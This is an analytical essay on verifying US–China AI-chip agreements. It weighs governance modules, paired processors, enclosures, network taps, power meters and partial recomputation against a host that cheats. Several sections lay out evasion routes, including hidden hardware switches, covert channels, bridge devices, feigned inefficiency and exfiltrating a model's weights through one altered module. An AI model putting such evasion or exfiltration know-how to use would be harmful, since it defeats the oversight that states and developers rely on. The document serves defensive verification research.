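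At one report a minute, the module could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 32 minutes. It could not send a whole AI model this way, because a one-terabyte file would take one module almost two million years and 16,000 modules more than a century. But the key might be enough if Chinese spies had already copied the encrypted file. The host can close this channel by requiring a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

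Remote shutdown is harder to rule out. If the module enforces the agreement, its published design lets it stop the accelerator, and whoever issues the operating licences can cause a shutdown by withholding them. The manufacturer could also add a secret command that stops every module at once during a military crisis. American engineers could take randomly chosen modules apart to look for such a command, much as the host of a nuclear inspection certifies equipment, but their microscopes would have the same limits as Beijing's.

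### The H20 dispute

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over what it called security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20, a weakened AI chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the statement in which the regulator gave two reasons: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking features, and American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

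One of these concerns what lawmakers wanted and the other what Nvidia could do, so neither is a finding about the H20. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain itself and submit proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025).

Nvidia replied that its products have no backdoors that allow remote access or control, as Qian (2025) reported in *Nvidia Says Its Chips Have No Backdoor Security Risks Amid Chinese Concerns*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia added that its chips should not have such features. Neither the regulator's suspicion nor Nvidia's denial proves whether the chips have backdoors. China could buy H20s and take them apart, but without Nvidia's layout its engineers would have had no reliable reference to compare them with.

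Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that by mid-August Chinese authorities had discouraged a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Besides suspecting a backdoor, China was trying to build up its own chip industry, so the guidance is weak evidence that anyone had found one. But it suggests that a state may reject a rival's hardware without publicly proving anything against it.

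### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025, members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act, one of the American proposals for tracking exported chips. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

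The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, citing unnamed sources, that congressional leaders had agreed to keep it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. They had not yet released the bill's final text, and Congress still had to vote on it.

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman, offered the most detailed recent version in June. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to require some way of showing whether exported AI chips have been illegally diverted. This could be a periodic on-site audit, a declaration by a reliable American company, or a location check over the network.

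A network check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the chip answers the server within 0.8 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 160 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 80 kilometres, or about 50 miles. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem further away. However, the check locates the chip's private key rather than the chip itself, so if someone has copied the key, a computer near the server can answer while the chip is in another country.

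The American chip industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the Act, later said that Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, notes that Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions. According to Eastland, Nvidia has since announced that some cloud companies outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for American government audits.

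Supporters and critics also disagree about whether the Act could lead to a kill switch. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, claims that it explicitly forbids kill switches, backdoors and spyware. Huizenga's version is weaker. Nothing in it directs the Commerce Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". On a plain reading, the Act does not oblige the Secretary to demand a kill switch, but it does not clearly prohibit one.

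The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes a version of the bill that would have required officials to assess kill switches and ways to check what a chip computes. Huizenga's version would still require them to consider stronger mechanisms after two years. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that the United States might start with location checks and add more later.

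Officials would also have to estimate the cost of defeating these stronger mechanisms on a large scale, and these estimates could also help designers of governance modules. The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, argues that the record should be compulsory because it could later help verify a treaty. Rehman also points out that "periodic" audits need not be random, and non-random audits would give a smuggler time to prepare.

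### Two processors that must agree

Two blocs that distrust each other could each make part of the module. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design and manufacture its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both processors, and the module could lock down if their outputs differed. Aarne and Petrie leave the engineering details for later work.

Suppose the American processor in a Texas data centre has a hidden switch that halves its count. The Chinese processor beside it would still report the full count, and because the two disagreed, the false report would not be accepted. To cheat, the United States would also have to compromise a chip it neither designed nor made. China could therefore worry much less about what the American factory had added to the American processor.

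An error in the shared specification would still affect both processors in the same way, and so would false data from the accelerator or the wiring. The Chinese processor would also spend years in an American building, where someone might open it and copy its key. Using two processors therefore makes the inspector depend less on the American chip factory but more on the enclosure.

Something also has to compare the two processors' outputs. Aarne and Petrie note that both sides would have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that does this. If the module only reports, the states may not need the mechanism, because each processor could sign its own report and officials in both capitals could compare the two. If the module has to decide whether to let data through, the comparison has to happen on the spot.

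In an interlock that encrypts data, the two processors would also have to combine their random numbers and use the same session keys. Otherwise they would encrypt the same data differently, and their outputs would never match. The Chinese processor would then hold keys to American data. It could not add stolen data to the encrypted traffic without causing a mismatch, but it might still leak some through its signature, its timing or faint radio emissions.

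Either bloc could also use its processor to stop the module. If a Chinese processor gave a wrong answer, or none, the accelerator would lock down. Ordinary faults would have the same effect. If 1% of processors failed each year, about 160 modules in a cluster of 16,000 would fail with one processor each, and 318 with two. The states could not tell from a mismatch which processor was wrong, so they might have to examine both. If the module only reported, the inspector would lose a report after a mismatch, but the accelerator would keep running.

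Neither the United States nor China has much reason to help the other deceive it, but the two might collude against everyone else, for example by both secretly ignoring a cap on training. Aarne and Petrie think that other countries could trust a paired module as long as they trusted the two not to collude in this way.

A second processor also adds to the cost. Aarne and Petrie say that an increase in overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% need not rule out the proposal, though they did not estimate these figures from a design. On $1 billion worth of accelerators, the difference would be $50 million. The second processor could also cause delays, because the pair could run only as fast as the slower chip, which would probably come from the bloc with the less advanced factories.

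### A third processor and a vote

Aircraft designers often deal with faulty computers by installing three and using the majority result. A governance module could use three processors in the same way. If one processor gave a false result, the other two would outvote it and show which one was wrong. If one stopped, the other two could keep working.

In general, if *k* of *n* processors have to agree, *k* dishonest builders can produce a false report and *n* − *k* + 1 can stop the module. The same rule applies to firmware updates that need *k* of *n* signatures.

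| Arrangement | Builders needed for a false report | Builders needed to stop the module |
|---|---|---|
| One processor | 1 | 1 |
| Two that must agree | 2 | 1 |
| Three, with a majority vote | 2 | 2 |
| Three that must all agree | 3 | 1 |

Voting is better than a matching pair at keeping data centres running, but it can be worse at preventing false reports. Suppose the host controls the processor it built and has a 10% chance of having secretly compromised each of the others. If there are only two processors and both have to agree, the host has a 10% chance of being able to cheat. If two out of three have to agree, it needs only one of the other two, and its chance rises to 19%. If all three have to agree, the chance falls to 1%, but any one builder can stop the module.

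The states would also have to find a third builder. If Japan made the third processor, Beijing might think that the United States controlled two of the three votes. Washington would have the same objection to a close partner of China. The vote helps only if each rival believes that the third builder would refuse to help the other.

### One enclosure inside another

Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting paired processors with nested enclosures, each designed and produced by a different bloc. American technicians might know a secret way through the American enclosure, but they would also have to get through the Chinese one.

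If one enclosure failed to report a break-in, the other could still detect it. But if both had a tamper response, either enclosure could disable the module, by accident or because its builder had planned it. Two enclosures would also give about twice as many false alarms as one. If the builders secretly shared the weaknesses of their enclosures, having two enclosures would offer third countries little protection.

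The order of the walls matters more to the host than to the inspector. Anyone tampering with the processors has to get through both walls, whichever is on the inside. But sensors in the inner wall are close to the accelerator, and some designs for tamper detection use antennas. The United States would probably not want Chinese antennas inside its servers, so it might insist on making the inner wall and leaving the outer one to China. With either order, heat would have to pass through both walls, and both states would have to attend every repair that opened them.

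### Enclosures built for the other side's chips

The blocs could also avoid duplication by swapping roles. In another of Aarne and Petrie's proposals, China would design and make the enclosures for American accelerators, and the United States would make those for Chinese ones. Each state would then have a strong reason to make an enclosure that the other could not defeat.

China would gain nothing from making an enclosure that failed to reveal American tampering. It might include a weakness so that its own spies could open the enclosure, but they would first have to reach the accelerator, which is in a building the United States controls. Aarne and Petrie expect that keeping the builder away from the chips would resolve many concerns about backdoors.

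China could still build its enclosure to show false signs of tampering. Other evidence, such as camera footage from both sides, might help settle the dispute. An enclosure that disables chips is more dangerous, because a false alarm would destroy American property. The arrangement therefore works best with tamper-evident enclosures, which cannot disable anything. Collusion would again mainly threaten third countries, and it would only require one state to tell the other how to defeat its enclosure.

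The same swap would not work for guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie warn that the builder could exploit a deliberate flaw in, for example, the operating licence mechanism to restrict the other bloc's chips in unexpected ways. A guarantee processor constantly receives data, licences and updates, any of which could carry a secret trigger, so the builder could exploit the flaw remotely. A simple tamper-evident enclosure receives no messages, so its builder would usually have to send someone to exploit a flaw. The processor also handles secret data and can block that data, whereas the enclosure only has to show whether someone has opened it.

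### Network taps

Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of external device that would require less of the accelerator and its manufacturer. Network taps would copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors would measure physical quantities such as power use. Both states would vet the devices, and some versions could be added to existing data centres.

Baker and colleagues count FlexHEG as a form of network tap, but a basic tap can be much simpler than an interlock. A piece of glass on an optical fibre can send part of the light to a recorder and let the rest continue. The glass has no software and cannot be set to block traffic. The recorder is more complicated, but it can belong to the host and stay in the host's building, as long as the inspector can tell whether anyone has changed its contents.

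A connection running constantly at 800 gigabits a second carries about 8.6 petabytes a day, far too much to keep for long. The recorder could instead store hashes of all the data and a random share of the data itself. The host would commit to the hashes before learning which parts the inspector wanted to check.

The inspector would still have to trust that the taps cover every connection. A tap on the data centre's network would miss the traffic between accelerators in the same rack. Baker and colleagues expect the strongest taps to need redesigned hardware close to the chips. If the accelerators encrypt their traffic, the host has to supply the keys.

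Even a perfect recording may not show what the cluster was doing. Inspectors would have to verify from the data passing between accelerators that the cluster ran only the work its operator declared, and Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. The data would include kernels, the small programs that accelerators run, but a developer could disguise one computation as another.

### Repeating part of the work

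Inspectors could check a declared computation by repeating some of it. During training, a developer regularly saves the state of the model. If the developer also keeps the data and code used between two saved states, inspectors can rerun the training from the first state on another computer and check whether it produces the second. Baker and colleagues propose doing this on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides can physically secure.

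Suppose a run has 10,000 of these steps and the inspector picks 100 at random after the developer has committed to all of them. The chance of picking at least one false step is 99.4% if 5% of the steps are false, and 63% if 1% are. If the run used 16,000 accelerators, repeating 1% of it at the same pace would take only 160, so the states could examine those much more thoroughly.

The inspector would still have to trust the trusted cluster's chips. If they were all American, Beijing might suspect them of having a hidden switch to approve false results. The states could run the same step on American and Chinese chips and compare the answers, which would extend the idea of matching processors to a whole computer. Neither set of chips could interfere with the main data centre, so a disagreement would lead to an investigation rather than a shutdown.

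Different chips can give slightly different answers to the same calculation because they add numbers in different orders and round the results. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000 and then adds another 4, it rounds to 1,000 both times. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. The states would have to fix the order of addition or accept small discrepancies, which a cheater might use to hide changes.

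Baker and colleagues also want tests for code and data that a developer has designed to fool a partial repeat. The host worries about bringing its secret model into a building that foreign inspectors help to guard, so the cluster might give inspectors only a pass or fail result, as nuclear instruments with information barriers do.

### Power meters and unused capacity

Repeating declared work cannot reveal work that the developer never declared. To detect undeclared work, Baker and colleagues propose adding up the computing power needed for all the declared work and comparing the total with an estimate of what the data centre used. Power meters and other analog sensors would provide the estimate.

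A meter is much easier to understand than a guarantee processor. The states could each put their own meter on the same cable and compare the readings. Neither meter would need to be able to cut the power. The states would have to limit how much detail the meters report, because rapid changes in power use may reveal what kind of work is under way. Inspectors would also have to search the building for cables that bypass the meters.

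Measurement errors leave some room for cheating. If 16,000 accelerators each used 1.2 kilowatts, together they would draw 19.2 megawatts. A 5% error could hide the work of about 800 accelerators.

The developer could hide more by pretending to be inefficient. Accelerators spend much of their time waiting for data, so training uses only part of their theoretical capacity. If a developer declares that its run used 30% of this capacity when it could have used 40%, the declared work needs only three-quarters of the declared time, which frees the equivalent of 4,000 of the 16,000 accelerators. A power meter might not reveal this, because the building is expected to use power throughout. The inspector would have to know how efficiently a good engineer could run the work and what its power use should look like. Baker and colleagues list this as another open problem.

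Three of Baker and colleagues' six methods need no special hardware: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They could begin sooner, and they might expose tampering that examining the modules under a microscope would miss. But Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of these methods unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people can lie.

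### Manufacture in a third country

If a third country made the modules, neither rival could order the factory's managers to alter them. Both could keep observers there on equal terms and take samples. A state that wanted to cheat would have to bribe or threaten staff, or infiltrate the factory, with a greater risk that someone would report it.

This protection would end if the host received the finished processors and loaded their keys alone. The modules would then count as host-provided under Brotz's rule about sole control. The third country, or the two rivals together, would therefore have to fit the processors into their enclosures and supervise the creation of their keys. The rivals would also need protection against the third country, which could add its own backdoor or sell one to either side.

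Taiwan has the most capable factories and made most of the world's leading accelerators in 2025, but it is probably not neutral enough, because China claims the island and the United States arms it. China might suspect American influence over the factory, and the United States might fear that China would seize it.

Modules made in countries allied with the United States would have a similar problem. The same defence package includes the Match Act, which aims to stop allied countries from selling certain chipmaking equipment to China. The Netherlands and Japan are home to the leading suppliers ASML and Tokyo Electron, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Eastland reports that American officials would first negotiate with key allies and then apply the controls to foreign companies anyway. Beijing could expect the United States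 to put similar pressure on a Dutch or Japanese factory that made governance modules.

Washington may not accept modules built by countries that trade heavily with both sides. In November 2026, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on shipments of advanced chips to Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. According to The Standard, Chinese companies had used these countries to access computing power for training AI models.

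More countries could make a small chip that holds the keys and checks the rules, because it could use older manufacturing processes. The United States and China might also choose two factories, each in a country that one of them trusts, and require the processors from both to agree. States outside both blocs would have the strongest reason to support this, since it would give some of them a part in making hardware they would all rely on. The United States and China would be more likely to accept it if they could still inspect the factories and reject a suspicious batch.

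### Where the two governments stand

The closest American and Chinese measures, the Chip Security Act and the H20 summons, deal with American chips abroad. Neither concerns hardware that the two states would build or inspect together. The Korea Times reported in November 2026 that the Trump administration had discussed the Act with lawmakers but had not endorsed it. Huizenga's version would impose no requirements on chips inside the United States, even under American supervision. A shared module would require the United States to let a rival monitor chips in American data centres, and China to accept hardware with some of the functions that its regulator treated as grounds for suspicion in 2025.

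## Whether scale and complexity defeat the nuclear approach

A sceptic could agree that the nuclear methods are sensible and still argue that they cannot work for AI chips. The argument has five premises:

1. Nuclear authentication works because the instruments are few, simple and open.
2. AI chips are none of these things.
3. A governance module cannot be much simpler than the accelerator it monitors.
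4. The host has to compromise only one module to break the agreement.
5. If a module reported falsely, the inspector would have no other way to find out.

If all five were true, an inspector would have no good reason to rely on modules built by the host.

Baker and colleagues come close to this conclusion for the present. They write that verification based on chips or attached devices "will likely be circumventable until there is substantial progress" on the research and infrastructure it needs. One hardware expert told them that security researchers had broken every hardware security module, a component dedicated to guarding keys and similar tasks, that they had got hold of. But Baker and colleagues also outline a plausible answer to every method of cheating they identified, and they think states could eventually have six largely independent ways to verify an agreement.

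Aarne and Petrie are more confident. They believe states could set up a basic system fairly quickly and, given enough time, could probably reach a very high degree of assurance. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because both depend on work that nobody has finished.

### How far nuclear authentication has been shown to work

Nuclear practice is weaker than the sceptic assumes. New START inspectors mostly ran basic checks with simple neutron counters, and the stricter procedures have been tested in exercises and demonstrations but never used under a treaty. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host could defeat most existing seals, locks and passwords without detection. If they are right, random selection is also in doubt, because it relies on seals.

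Nuclear specialists want "simple and open" instruments but have not always used them. Vavrek and colleagues' experiment used a sodium iodide crystal about 10 centimetres across, which flashes when a gamma ray hits it. A light sensor and a commercial digitiser passed the signals to a small Intel computer running the Ubuntu Linux operating system. The researchers compare the detector to one in the Trusted Radiation Identification System, which has measured real nuclear weapons, but they do not expect treaty inspections to use such a general-purpose computer.

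An inspector would struggle to authenticate that computer. Linux contains millions of lines of code, and according to Baker and colleagues, people have found more than 1,000 security vulnerabilities in it in recent years. Many Intel processors also contain a second, closed-source processor called the Management Engine, which Petrie and Aarne mention as related to the guarantee processor. A small guarantee processor with an open design would be easier to check than Linux or the Management Engine.

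The first premise is therefore false as a description of what inspectors have achieved. The weaker claim that authentication is easier when instruments are few, simple and open still holds. This does little to help supporters of governance modules, since they have no nuclear success that they could simply copy.

### The instrument and the module compared

The table compares a radiation instrument with a module that has an interlock at the network connection.

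| | Radiation instrument | Governance module |
|---|---|---|
| Number | One to three sets at each point of entry under New START | Up to one per accelerator, so potentially millions |
| Electronics | A detector and a small computer | A small processor, encryption circuits, sensors and an enclosure |
| Manufacturing process | Older chips are fast enough | Older for keys and rules, probably newer for the fastest work |
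| What the host can feed in | Button presses, settings and the object being measured | Up to 100 gigabytes of data a second |
| Time in the host's hands | Brief examinations, and storage between visits | Several years of continuous use |
| What one hidden switch gains | A false result for every object measured | False reports about one accelerator, or a copy of one AI model |

The numbers are far larger than in the nuclear case. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone. But if a million modules are made from one set of masks, the inspector has only one design to understand. And if a given share of the modules has been altered, the number the inspector must sample to find an altered one hardly depends on the size of the fleet. Large numbers cause more trouble after manufacture, when the inspector has to keep track of every module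 and return to check for tampering.

The number of chips also makes mistakes expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A flaw in a separate module would be much cheaper to correct. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would normally accept an extra cost of 1% to 2%. If a module cost 2% as much as its accelerator, replacing 4 million modules would cost $2.4 billion, plus the labour of fitting them.

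The guarantee processor had no finished design when Petrie and Aarne wrote, so its complexity can't be compared by transistor count. The 28 nm chip in the electron-microscope experiment gives a rough sense of scale, with about 1.5 million cells on roughly one square millimetre. At that density, a chip of 800 square millimetres, about the size of a large accelerator, would hold some 1.2 billion cells, and leading accelerators are denser still. The states can avoid most of this complexity by putting the guarantee processor on its own chip.

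The host of a governance module has far more opportunities to activate a hidden switch than the host of a nuclear instrument. Designers of a nuclear instrument can limit its inputs, for example by removing the bar-code reader or ignoring the length of a button press. An interlock has to accept whatever data the accelerator needs, because its job is to pass that data on. At 100 gigabytes a second, a module would handle more than 3 billion gigabytes a year, and the host could hide a trigger anywhere in that data.

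The module would also spend much longer out of the inspector's sight than nuclear inspection equipment does. Vavrek and colleagues report that under New START, the host could examine inspection equipment for eight hours with inspectors present, and stored it between visits. A governance module would stay in the host's data centre for as long as its accelerator remains useful at the frontier of AI, an estimated 2.7 to 3.9 years.

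However, the large number of modules helps the inspector in one respect. One false module in a cluster of 16,000 would hide only about 0.006% of the cluster's work. By contrast, if a host removed a tenth of the nuclear material from each of 100 warheads, and one instrument with a hidden switch measured them all, that instrument would hide the removal of ten warheads' worth of material.

The second premise is true of accelerators but only partly true of modules. Modules are at a disadvantage because there are many of them, they spend years in the host's custody and they must accept data. How complex they are depends on which functions the states give them.

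### Whether the module inherits the accelerator's complexity

Petrie and Aarne designed the interlock to avoid this problem by treating the accelerator as a black box. The same type of interlock could then monitor several kinds of accelerator, and the accelerators' designers would have to disclose less.

This is a good answer for rules about which accelerators may work together or how much data they may exchange. A rule about what the accelerators compute requires more, so Petrie and Aarne propose that the module record each operation and the data it used. They estimate that an accelerator runs about ten small programs a second and that each takes a kilobyte to describe. One accelerator would therefore add 10 kilobytes a second to the record. If 100,000 worked together, they would add a gigabyte a second, and a million would add 10 gigabytes a second, which is faster than a storage drive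 can write.

No single module could keep such a record, so the modules would have to divide it and analyse it together. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable approach to develop and expect it to need significant research. Counting operations, by contrast, needs only a small log. A more complex rule therefore requires more complex software in the module, even if the circuits stay the same.

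The black box also has limits when the host made the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne warn that a calculation becomes difficult to check if its result depends on data inside the accelerator that the module cannot read. A host could also design an accelerator that doesn't do what its published instructions describe. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning a random sample of the accelerator's programs on chips that both states have secured, to confirm that the instructions do what the host says they do.

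Those chips would ideally be a different type, since another accelerator from the same factory might have the same hidden function. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees warned that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing power. Imitating one second of an accelerator's work would take an equally powerful machine nearly three hours, so inspectors could do this only for very small samples.

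### Whether speed requires an advanced chip

Another objection is that an interlock fast enough to keep up with an accelerator would need an advanced manufacturing process, which would make it harder to inspect. Encryption alone may not require an advanced process. The standard AES cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes. Suppose an older chip runs at 500 million cycles a second and each of its encryption circuits completes one block per cycle. One circuit would encrypt 8 gigabytes a second, so 13 could handle a network connection of 100 gigabytes a second.

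Petrie and Aarne note that their chosen method encrypts each block separately, so the circuits could work in parallel. The circuits would also be identical, so inspectors could compare them under a microscope. However, an H100 would need 113 circuits for the 900 gigabytes a second it can exchange with neighbouring accelerators, and 375 for the traffic to its memory.

Other tasks are harder to do with older technology. The interlock has to send and receive signals at these speeds, and it may have to recheck trillions of the accelerator's operations each second. Petrie and Aarne describe an easier version that leaves encryption to other hardware and reads data from a buffer, where the data is stored temporarily on its way to the network. The inspector would then have to trust the other hardware to send exactly what was in the buffer.

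The objection is therefore strongest for an interlock close to the accelerator. Baker and colleagues point out that monitoring each chip's traffic would mean modifying some of the fastest and most proprietary parts of the system, including memory packaged with the accelerator. If the host makes the accelerator, the inspector would need the host's help. An interlock further away could be slower and simpler but would miss more.

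### Paths around the interlock

The black box works only if the interlock is on every data path, and Nvidia's NVL72 rack has several, according to Petrie and Aarne. The accelerators exchange data over NVLink inside the rack, and a "backend" network connects them to other racks. A "frontend" network connects them to the internet and to the storage that holds saved copies of the model. Technicians monitor the equipment over a third network.

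An interlock on the backend network alone would record much of a large training run but could miss the finished model leaving through the frontend. The states could put interlocks on all the declared connections, but a host could add an undeclared one. Petrie and Aarne mention "bridge devices" that would secretly join clusters the host had declared as separate. Two runs that each stayed below a cap could then be halves of one larger run.

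A host that made the accelerators could also build in a radio transmitter, or have them send signals by varying their power use. Such a hidden channel would be more useful the faster it was. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, which would fill 671 gigabytes at one byte each. At a thousand bits a second, the channel would take 170 years to send them out. At a million bits a second it would take 62 days, and at a billion, an hour and a half.

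Joining two training runs would require a faster path, because the two halves must keep exchanging results. Each exchange of a complete set of parameters would take an hour and a half at a billion bits a second. A host could exchange results less often, and Baker and colleagues note growing success in training models across many smaller clusters. For now, though, a path fast enough to be useful would probably be a cable or another device that an inspector could find.

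Baker and colleagues recommend using physical inspections, cameras and sensors to look for hidden paths, and barriers to block them. They also suggest a test in which a device on the network fills most of a cluster's memory with known data and asks for it back. Suppose an accelerator has 80 gigabytes of memory and receives random data at 100 gigabytes a second. Its memory would fill in 0.8 seconds, and in that time a hidden path carrying a billion bits a second could move out only 0.1 gigabytes of other data. The test would not reveal extra memory that the host had built into the accelerator, so inspectors would still want to examine a few accelerators.

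The third premise is therefore too strong. An inspector has to know every way the accelerator can store data or communicate, but not how it multiplies numbers. This is a smaller task than authenticating the whole accelerator, though the inspector still has to examine a proprietary chip made by the host.

### How many altered modules a violation needs

The claim that one compromised module is enough is true for some rules but badly wrong for others. The table uses the training runs for Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, with one module per accelerator. The last column applies if the inspector samples one module in a thousand.

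| What the host wants to do | Altered modules needed | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Hide nine-tenths of a run on 16,000 accelerators | 14,400 | Over 99.99% |
| Hide nine-tenths of a run on 2,048 accelerators | 1,844 | 84% |
| Hide half of a run on 2,048 accelerators | 1,024 | 64% |
| Use one copy of a finished model for a forbidden purpose | About 9 | 0.9% |
| Remove a model from the protected system | 1 | 0.1% |

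Nine accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold a model of DeepSeek V3's size at one byte per parameter. Running the model would take some additional memory, and offering it to millions of people would take many more accelerators.

One altered module may be enough to remove a model because all of the model's data can pass through it. At 100 gigabytes a second, a 671-gigabyte model would take about seven seconds. If the module kept a readable copy of its session keys, or sent the data out unencrypted, the host could record the model outside.

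The copy is useful only if the host has somewhere to run it. A few unregistered accelerators might be enough for a small project, such as adapting the model for a secret military purpose. To use it on a large scale, the host would need a secret data centre, which is much harder to hide than one altered chip. The host can therefore break the rule with a single module, but that alone does not allow the large-scale use that the rule was also meant to prevent.

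The estimate that a host would need thousands of altered modules to evade a training cap also assumes that the inspector checks the data each run starts from. Otherwise the host could pass a half-trained model from one run to the next through a module that discards its log, and would need perhaps one or two altered modules for each transfer.

The need for thousands of altered modules would not stop a manufacturer that can change its masks, unless the inspector can detect the change in a sample of them.

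The number of modules a host would have to alter will probably shrink over time. Baker and colleagues expect violations to become easier as chips improve and developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power. For example, if the number of accelerators needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a host that had to alter 14,400 modules at first would need to alter only 900 after four years. The chance that a sample of one in a thousand modules included any altered ones would then fall to 59%.

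Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably cannot indefinitely prevent a particular capability from spreading. Aarne and Petrie reply that it may not have to, because the improvements that let a capability spread also help those with the most chips, who will still have the most powerful models. An agreement could concentrate on those models and use the time it gains to prepare defences against the rest. If so, the relevant number of altered modules would remain in the thousands, even as older capabilities spread beyond the agreement's control.

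### Evidence from outside the modules

A host that cheats on a large training run has to involve people, and they may talk. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in the papers on three models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had 287, including 85 core contributors. Meta's Llama 3 had 529, and Google's Gemini had 1,254. These lists probably leave out many others, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

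Most people working on a forbidden run would not need to know that the modules were false, because they could believe that the government had declared the run. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has reported, to compare with what they know. They also suggest anonymous reporting, financial rewards and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, which would make it harder for a government to silence a witness.

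The chance that someone reveals a violation depends heavily on how many people know about it. Suppose each has a 1% chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. If 200 people know, there is an 87% chance that at least one will reveal it within a year. If 20 know, the chance is 18%. A government can reduce the chance further by choosing loyal people and watching them closely.

Far fewer people might know about the hidden switch itself. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that many people at a chip company would normally know about a change to an existing mask, because such a change requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail. But if the host had included the switch in the first set of masks, no later change would need approval. The factory's staff could print the altered circuit without knowing it differed from the published design.

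A single informant could still do great damage to the host. Anyone who learned the secret number that activates the switch could prove in minutes that the switch exists. The inspector would send the number to a sampled module and watch the reported count fall by half. Other countries could repeat the test on their own samples without knowing or trusting the source.

Intelligence agencies would look for such informants. Aarne and Petrie also expect them to watch for AI researchers who suddenly change their behaviour, investigate possible front companies, and search satellite images for unexplained buildings. The IAEA has likewise often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies, as with the suspected reactor in Syria that Israel bombed in 2007.

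Satellites can help to find a hidden data centre, but they cannot show that modules in a known one are reporting falsely. An agency would need a human source or access to the host's computers to detect that. Baker and colleagues note that better security for AI systems could make this kind of spying harder. Intelligence is also hard to share, because publishing the evidence may expose its source. It is most useful for directing inspections, for instance to a suspicious batch of modules or part of a circuit.

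Power meters and repeated computations give the inspector evidence that does not depend on the modules. Like whistleblowers, they work best against large violations. If the modules had a 50% chance of exposing a violation and all other evidence had an independent 50% chance, the combined chance would be 75%. In practice the two chances would not be fully independent, because a government that could corrupt the modules might also control the staff and tamper with the meters.

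Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the method least likely to be detected. A module therefore does not have to be perfect to be useful. If the inspector has a 60% chance of discovering false modules and a 30% chance of discovering a secret data centre, the host will prefer the data centre, and further work on authenticating modules will do little to deter cheating. If the secret data centre is more likely to be discovered, the host will prefer false modules, and the inspector should pay more attention to them.

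The fifth premise is therefore false for large training runs, although the strength of the other evidence is uncertain. Baker and colleagues expect fewer people to be involved as AI systems take over more of the engineering. They suggest training those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but a government could remove this behaviour, perhaps with only a few people knowing.

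The premise is close to true for the removal of a single model. A few people could remove one with hardly any effect on a data centre's power use. Baker and colleagues doubt that staff or power meters could reliably reveal violations this small, and think that only security features in the chips or devices monitoring the network might do so. The inspector would then depend almost entirely on the modules to check compliance with the rule against removing models, the only rule that a single altered module can break.
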